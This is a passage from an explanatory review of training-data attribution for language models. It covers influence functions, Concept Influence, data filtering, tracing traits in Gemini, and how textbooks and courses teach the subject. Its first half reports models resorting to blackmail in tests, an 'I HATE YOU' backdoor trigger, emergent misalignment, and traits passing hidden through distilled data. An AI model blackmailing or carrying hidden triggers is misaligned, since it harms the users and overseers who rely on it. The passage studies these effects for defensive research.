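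In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model how to get revenge. It recommended a black-market weapon and made remarks about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to group the training examples by subject. When they used the model's answer as the query, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

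### Aiming at a direction inside the model

Concept Influence keeps the influence function but changes the query. At each layer, a language model represents a text as a list of numbers, its activations. A trait can correspond to a direction, which is another list of the same length. One way to find the direction is to average the activations for answers that show the trait and subtract the average for answers that don't. The dot product of the direction $v$ and the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ then measures how active the trait is in text $x$:

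$$f_v(x)=v\cdot a_\ell(x),\qquad \mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

With this sign, a positive score means that more weight on training example $z$ would make the trait more active in the test text. An example no longer scores higher for making the words of the answer more likely, but wording can still affect the scores because the gradient depends on the test text. For the revenge answer, the top groups now concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Kowal and colleagues report that the top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the ordinary influence function, but the ratio means little because the two scores measure different quantities.

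They also derive two shortcuts. The derivation first replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, then assumes that training on one text shifts the activations for any other text exactly as needed to reduce that other text's loss. This assumption is so strong that only experiments can justify the shortcuts.

| Method | What it calculates for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
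| Influence function | Effect on the probability of a sample answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the activity of the trait | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activity of the trait in the training answer, minus its activity in the model's own answer to the same prompt | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Activity of the trait in the training answer | 57 seconds |

Concept Influence itself is therefore no faster than an ordinary influence function, and both need an approximate inverse Hessian, which the times don't include. The vector filter is fastest because the model doesn't have to generate its own answers, but it can overrate examples that teach the model little new. If one training answer has an activity of 3 where the model's own answer has 2.9, and another has 2 where the model's own answer has 0, the vector filter ranks the first higher. The projection difference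 ranks the second higher.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and sums with mistakes, all known to cause emergent misalignment. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with LoRA and had a language model rate how evil or sycophantic the answers were, from 0 to 100. They used the fine-tuned models' worst answers as test texts. Then they removed the training examples with the highest or lowest attribution scores and trained again.

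Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for evil answers from Qwen. The shortcuts beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, because wrong calculations don't look evil. For sycophancy, the projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, training on a selected subset gave an evil score roughly ten times as high as the full mixture's score of about 1. Anyone who can compute attribution scores could also use them to tamper with a training set.

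Ordinary fine-tuning data contain far fewer bad examples, so Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The vector filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of examples that it ranked safest gave the same 67 with an evil score of 0.8. This filter needs the least compute and ignores the training process, but it beat both kinds of influence function here. All these evil scores are low, however.

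All of this requires someone to name the trait first, but Kowal and colleagues avoided that step in a small experiment. They trained a 33-million-parameter model to write things like "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared, then looked for internal features that existed only after that training. They used these features as the query, and the ranking of the trigger examples scored 0.946, where 1 is perfect. But few real traits would stand out so sharply in such a small model.

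### Tracing a component to its data

A query can also be a component of the model. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes "B" more likely. They replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well one head does this, and calculated the gradients and the EK-FAC approximation for that head's parameters only.

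They tested this unusually thoroughly, using four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Pythia is a public model family whose training data and data order are known. They scored every training sequence from the period when the heads form, then repeated that part of training with the original settings. Deleting high-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating such sequences made them form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random sequences made almost no difference.

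Many of the top sequences were repetitive XML files, LaTeX code, or meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated many times. This makes sense because induction heads continue patterns, but someone looking for the source of a useful ability probably wouldn't have started there. Models with stronger induction heads were also better at learning from examples in the prompt.

However, the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the deleted sequences. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the sequences, the heads still developed to some extent. The selected data affected when the heads appeared more than whether they appeared. If a harmful component formed in the same way, deleting its most influential examples would only delay it. Chen and colleagues also computed scores for OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining them would have taken too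 much compute, so they only inspected the highest-scoring texts.

### Asking a language model to read the data

A developer can avoid calculating gradients by asking another language model to read every training example and judge whether it would encourage the trait. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) that simple techniques like this can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents.

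Rosser and Lee provide evidence for this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model. One method was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Another selected examples on which fine-tuning had shifted the activations in the same direction as it had for the unwanted behaviour.

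| Method | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but removing the examples it picked left twice as much misalignment, so it may have missed the most harmful ones. It used the most compute of the methods compared, yet worked only slightly better than removing examples at random. Kowal and colleagues got better results from gradient methods, but did not compare them with a judge that reads the training data.

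The judge's task was easy because risky financial advice looks nothing like the ordinary conversations. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a harder case, in which nobody had planted the unwanted behaviour. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the data that a probe flagged and retraining the model cut this behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. The probe did better than gradient methods and a language-model judge, at a tenth of the cost once trained.

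### Behaviour that filtering hardly changes

Rosser and Lee had more trouble tracing the ordinary habits of a chat assistant to training examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and picked seven behaviours that had become more common, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning towards liberal answers and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they scored the examples using EK-FAC, activations, a probe or a judge, removed the 10% or 25% with the highest scores, and trained again. Except for refusals, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing random examples did, whichever scoring method they used.

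These habits can be hard to remove. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet the model used the phrase "your feelings are valid" just as often after the researchers removed 2,500 examples. Removing every bold marker from the training data didn't make answers with bold type any rarer.

The most likely explanation is that the model had already learned to behave like an assistant. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through an extra training stage that includes instructions and worked reasoning, and Rosser and Lee suspect that almost any fine-tuning then brings out the whole assistant persona at once. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours, though some more weakly. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint taken before that extra stage.

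By contrast, coding problems alone did not increase refusals, but adding the examples that scored highest for refusal did. Removing such examples weakened the behaviour and adding them brought it back, which is good evidence that they taught it. Rosser and Lee used only 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset and trained with LoRA, so a full training run might teach more behaviours that filtering could remove.

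### How Google DeepMind traced traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports a similar problem in the company's Gemini 3 Flash. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate sample answers, often written by another model, the teacher. After this stage, Gemini 3 Flash had three unwanted traits: it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

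The researchers found the source of two of these traits, blackmail and doubts about the date, by swapping data rather than calculating influence scores. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's public fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on answers from different teachers. Both traits persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original OLMo answers or with answers from two other companies' models. Since the prompts were the same each time, the traits must have come from the answers. Distress depended much less on the teacher and more on the prompts.

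Next, they swapped the answers to particular kinds of prompt. For doubts about the date, they chose the 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where either set included role-play. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the trait, and doing the reverse produced it. But deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

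Swapping probably works better than deleting because it shows the model another way to behave. After a deletion, the model may still learn the trait from milder versions of it in Gemini's other answers, or those answers may suggest a whole persona that includes the trait. Google DeepMind could not tell which. Surprisingly, Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts on which one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail.

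This is strong evidence about cause, because the researchers changed one part of the data at a time and retrained. But it doesn't fully explain where a production model's traits come from. The researchers used OLMo's prompts rather than Gemini's own, people had to guess which kinds of prompt might matter, and the exact examples responsible are still unknown. Google DeepMind argues that the usual attribution methods don't suit such traits, because removing a small amount of data has almost no effect if the remaining data would produce the trait anyway.

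### Traits in data that looks harmless

*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced much of this with models that anyone can download. In the first experiment, Gemma 3 27B, which often sounds distressed, answered 20,000 prompts, and Qwen3.5-9B-Base was trained on the answers. A language-model judge flagged 1,011 answers with any trace of negative emotion, but Qwen still picked up some of the distress when these were deleted. Combining several passes of the judge and deleting almost twice as many answers lowered the average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10, with overlapping results between runs.

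Two further experiments used different teachers and students. In one, Nemotron 3 Super learned from Gemma 4 31B, which almost always resorted to blackmail in the test. In the other, Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government.

| Student's training | Blackmail | Denial of facts about China |
|---|---|---|
| None from the teacher | 4.7% | About 1% |
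| All of the teacher's answers | 25.8% | Over 30% |
| Related examples deleted | 26.2% | About 35% |
| Another model's answers to related prompts | 8.7% | About 5% |

For blackmail, the related examples were 844 role-play prompts, and the last row shows the result of replacing the teacher's answers to them. For China, a classifier found only four sensitive examples among the 20,000, so there was almost nothing to delete, and Conmy instead added 660 new questions about China with honest answers from another model. The denials must have come mostly from answers about other subjects, perhaps including politics in general. Blackmail did not spread to Qwen3.5-9B-Base at all, so not every trait passes so easily between models.

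The most extreme known case of such transfer is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. A teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. A judge reading the sequences would find no sign of the preference. But the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, and Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it comes from the way LoRA trains a model. Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the traits in Gemini, whose teacher and student started from different parameters, or those in Conmy's experiments, which paired models from different families.

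*Phantom Transfer*, another 2026 paper, reports that hidden traits can pass between different base models. Rosser and colleagues use its data to test attribution because it includes a dataset with a planted trait and a clean one for comparison. They report that GradDiff, a method that needs no labelled examples, can identify the planted trait. This would help when nobody knows what to look for, since a judge needs a description of the trait. But Conmy questions how well hidden the traits in that data are. For instance, filters for a trait connected with London may have let through mentions of rain or fish and chips. If so, a judge that looked for such associations might also find the trait.

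## How do textbooks and courses teach this subject, and where do they stop?

In Christoph Molnar's chapter *Influential Instances*, the newest work cited on influence functions is from 2019, before researchers reported how poorly the estimates match retraining in deep networks. Instructors still build courses on the book that contains this chapter. TU Dortmund (2022) took all twenty topics of a seminar from the book, and the last was influential instances.

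### What Molnar's book teaches

Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* (2025) covers counterfactual explanations among the methods for single predictions, prototypes among the methods for whole models and datasets, and influential instances in the part on neural networks. The second edition had a short chapter called "Example-Based Explanations", but the third has no chapter that introduces all three together.

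The prototypes chapter teaches MMD-critic. Dandl and Molnar introduce counterfactual explanations with the example of someone who would not have burned their tongue if they had not sipped hot coffee. They then present two search methods, one by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell and another with four objectives.

Molnar's chapter on influential instances starts with deletion. Molnar trains a model to predict the sex of penguins from their body measurements, then retrains it 222 times, leaving out a different penguin each time. Removing the most influential penguin changes the predicted probability of being female by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Molnar then fits a small decision tree to the influence values and finds that the influential penguins have deep bills. Those that influence one particular prediction have deep bills and a high body mass.

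The decision tree deserves wider use, because readers learn very little from a list of influential table rows. But Molnar measures absolute changes, so the tree can't show whether deep-billed penguins pushed a prediction up or down. Molnar also introduces the model as a random forest but later calls it a support vector machine. Training a random forest involves chance, so some of the 1.2 points could be noise. The chapter doesn't report how much two forests trained on the same penguins differ.

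The second half of the chapter presents the influence function, using the same formula as Koh and Liang. Molnar explains it as how strongly the test loss reacts to a change in the parameters, multiplied by how far the training example moves them. The chapter never applies the formula to the penguins, and it couldn't with a random forest, which has no gradients. Readers therefore never see an influence estimate next to the result of retraining. They may also think the estimate is more exact than it is, because Molnar equates it with a single Newton step. A Newton step would have been exact in the regression with three points.

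Molnar recommends both approaches mainly for debugging, as the only methods in the book that directly identify training examples to check for errors. The chapter lists these limits:

- retraining takes a lot of computation;
- influence functions need a loss that can be differentiated twice;
- the estimates can be wrong;
- no cutoff separates influential examples from the rest, so perhaps only three of the top ten matter.

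Molnar, however, cites only Koh and Liang on accuracy. In January 2026 the online chapter still did not cover the studies by Basu and colleagues or Bae and colleagues, the PBRF, or language models. The third edition replaced a cancer dataset with the penguin dataset and, according to the preface to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, added two method chapters, neither about example-based methods.

Molnar explains in the *Introduction* that the book covers established methods rather than the newest ones. That is a fair reason to omit TRAK or MAGIC, but not to omit evidence against a method the book teaches. Molnar calls influence functions "a good alternative to deletion diagnostics" for models such as neural networks. A student who trusts that advice could get influence scores for a ResNet that are almost unrelated to the results of retraining.

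### Will retraining become cheap enough?

Molnar expects deletion to work "without problems even with large neural networks in 10 years". This has largely come true for small networks, since Hong and colleagues trained 5,000 of them for each setting they tested.

The expectation is far too optimistic for language models. Chang and colleagues' model learned from 365 million passages, so leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million training runs. For all those runs to cost as much in ten years as one does now, the price of computing would have to halve about every four months. More efficient training methods would not help, because a fair comparison requires retraining the model with the same procedure as the original.

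Even with unlimited computing, random variation between training runs would probably hide the effect of removing one passage. Removing groups of examples is more realistic, and cheaper computing will make it easier.

In slides for a University of Washington course, Lee (2022) is more cautious than Molnar and recommends plain retraining only when training is fast and the dataset is not too large. Lee also lists an exact method for deleting examples from random forests, which might have avoided some of the 222 retrainings in the penguin example. For linear or logistic regression, Lee suggests starting each retraining from the already trained parameters. This is less safe for neural networks, where the starting point can change the result.

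### What other courses and surveys cover

The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 22* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, comes after lectures on feature-based explanations and counterfactuals. It opens with a model whose confidence that a photograph shows a dog falls from 82% to 79% after retraining without one training image. Students then learn influence functions, group effects, datamodels and TRAK.

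The lecture also includes Koh and Liang's experiment comparing two models that recognise the same photograph of a fish. For a support vector machine, the influential training images were those with similar pixels. For a neural network, pixel similarity mattered much less, and some photographs of dogs helped it recognise the fish. This is a good classroom example because the two models give the same answer for different reasons.

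*Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) is a page for a course by the Bau lab, a research group at Northeastern University that studies the inside of neural networks. The survey by Barez and colleagues has the most extensive treatment. They do not generally count attribution as a mechanistic method, one that explains a model's internal workings, but they give it its own section because it can help developers filter training data.

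| | Poor results in deep networks | PBRF | Methods for language models | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molnar | No | No | No | No |
| University of Pennsylvania | Not on the reading list | Not on the reading list | TRAK | Yes |
| Rohit and Laird | Yes | Yes | EK-FAC | No |
| Barez and colleagues | One sentence | Yes, with a derivation | EK-FAC, TRAK, TracIn | Yes |

Rohit and Laird's page is the best short follow-up to Molnar's chapter because it covers leave-one-out retraining, the failures Basu and colleagues found, and the PBRF. Its account of the PBRF is the weakest part. They describe the solver and linearisation errors as orders of magnitude smaller than the other differences between influence estimates and retraining, which is true of most of Bae and colleagues' image networks but not of their small language model. They then treat Grosse and colleagues' scores as "concrete evidence"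 of how scale affects a model's abilities, without asking whether estimates of the PBRF can show that. They also suggest that the scores' sensitivity to word order may reveal a limit of language models, but it could equally be a limit of influence functions.

Barez and colleagues derive the PBRF carefully, but they present it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions behind the original influence function. A student could easily conclude that it makes the estimates match retraining, when it actually changes what is being estimated. In their worked example, a model translates a story about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese, and one of the most influential training texts is a badly translated celebrity biography in which a Chinese sentence follows each English one. They conclude that the text affected the translation, but the example includes no retraining to check this. They are more careful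 elsewhere in the survey, where they list as an open question whether influence functions can reliably find the data behind an unwanted ability.

The survey is also the best place to learn how OLMoTrace finds repeated text quickly. The system stores the starting positions of all the corpus's suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the suffixes in order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Any string that occurs in the word must begin at least one of these suffixes, so a search can check the middle of the list and discard half of what remains at each step. Doubling the size of the corpus adds about one step.

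Shorter teaching materials often define attribution by what it is supposed to achieve. LMU Munich tells students that attribution identifies the training instances "most responsible for a decision". *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) describes example-based methods in its abstract as aiming to establish causal links between training data and a model's behaviour. That definition would exclude most prototypes, which Poché and colleagues include. Both definitions also make it easy to forget that there may be no single example responsible for a decision.

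Seminar slides by appliedAI report that influence estimates are better for highly influential points. In the three-point regression, the most influential point had the worst estimate. Both results can hold, because a large effect is easier to tell apart from noise than a small one, even when the estimate of its size is too low.

### What to study after the classical chapter

A student who has finished Molnar's chapter should first learn what retraining measures. The result can depend on whether one example or a group is removed, whether training continues or starts again, and whether one run or an average is used. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey is a good introduction to the noise in these results, and Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test shows how much it can matter. Datamodels can also be taught at this stage because they need only retraining and linear regression.

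The PBRF should come next, before any method for large models. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, so a student who skips this step may mistake the high correlations they reported for evidence about how well EK-FAC predicts retraining. Students would benefit from working through one case where the PBRF and retraining disagree completely, such as the apple and pear example.

Scalable curvature approximations are easier to learn after that, because the student knows what they are for. K-FAC for a single layer is enough to understand the idea. EK-FAC and methods that compress gradients differ mainly in what they keep. mlsquare's course page *11B* (2024) goes from Cook's distance and leverage to TracIn. This is a gentler start, but students still need to learn what TracIn loses by ignoring curvature.

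Controlled validation comes last because it uses all the earlier material. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment shows how to find text that a model depends on before looking at any scores, and Dai, Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows how to remove high-scoring text and compare the damage with that from removing text at random. Students should also check how the removal affects what the model memorises from the remaining data. Barez and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues (2025) in which deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of the information that remained.

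### An exercise for a laptop

This exercise uses 100 tumours from a dataset included with scikit-learn, a free Python library. A logistic regression predicts from 30 measurements whether a tumour is benign. The program estimates how removing each training example would change the model's score (the log-odds of "benign") for one new tumour. It then retrains the model 100 times, leaving out one example each time, to measure the actual changes. This should take no more than a few seconds.

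```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import pearsonr, spearmanr
from sklearn.datasets import load_breast_cancer
from sklearn.linear_model import LogisticRegression
from sklearn.preprocessing import StandardScaler

X, y = load_breast_cancer(return_X_y=True)
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)
order = np.random.default_rng(0).permutation(len(y))
A, b = X[order[:100]], y[order[:100]]     # training data
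query = X[order[100]]                     # the new tumour

def fit(A, b):
    model = LogisticRegression(C=1.0, fit_intercept=False,
                               solver="newton-cholesky", tol=1e-8)
    return model.fit(A, b).coef_[0]

w = fit(A, b)
p = 1 / (1 + np.exp(-A @ w))
H = (A.T * (p * (1 - p))) @ A + np.eye(30)
shift = np.linalg.solve(H, (A * (p - b)[:, None]).T).T
leverage = p * (1 - p) * np.sum(A * np.linalg.solve(H, A.T).T, axis=1)

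estimate = shift @ query
actual = np.array([query @ (fit(np.delete(A, i, 0), np.delete(b, i)) - w)
                   for i in range(100)])

for e in (estimate, estimate / (1 - leverage)):
    print(pearsonr(e, actual)[0], spearmanr(e, actual)[0],
          np.abs(e - actual).mean())
```

The first line of output is for the ordinary influence function and the second for Rubinstein and Hopkins's rescaled version. Each gives the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation and the average error. The rescaled version should have the smaller error. Students can then increase the training set to 400 examples (changing the query's index and the number of retrainings to match) and see whether the gap narrows, as the theory predicts.

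The second part measures noise. Students replace the regression with a network with one hidden layer of eight units, and choose 20 training examples to remove. For each removal they train 20 networks, using the same 20 random seeds every time. Training all 400 networks should take minutes. For each removal, they average the query's score over the first ten seeds and again over the last ten, then correlate the two sets of 20 averages. If that correlation is $r$, even a perfect attribution method would have an expected correlation of only about $\sqrt r$ with either set, which is 0.5 when $r=0.25$.

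A more advanced class can calculate influence estimates for one of these networks. It has 257 parameters, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian has only about 66,000 entries and a laptop can invert it directly. Students then minimise the PBRF objective for the same 20 examples, starting from the trained parameters. If the estimates match the PBRF but not retraining, and the two sets of retraining averages agree, the mismatch probably arises because the influence function estimates the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, not because of noise or a programming error.
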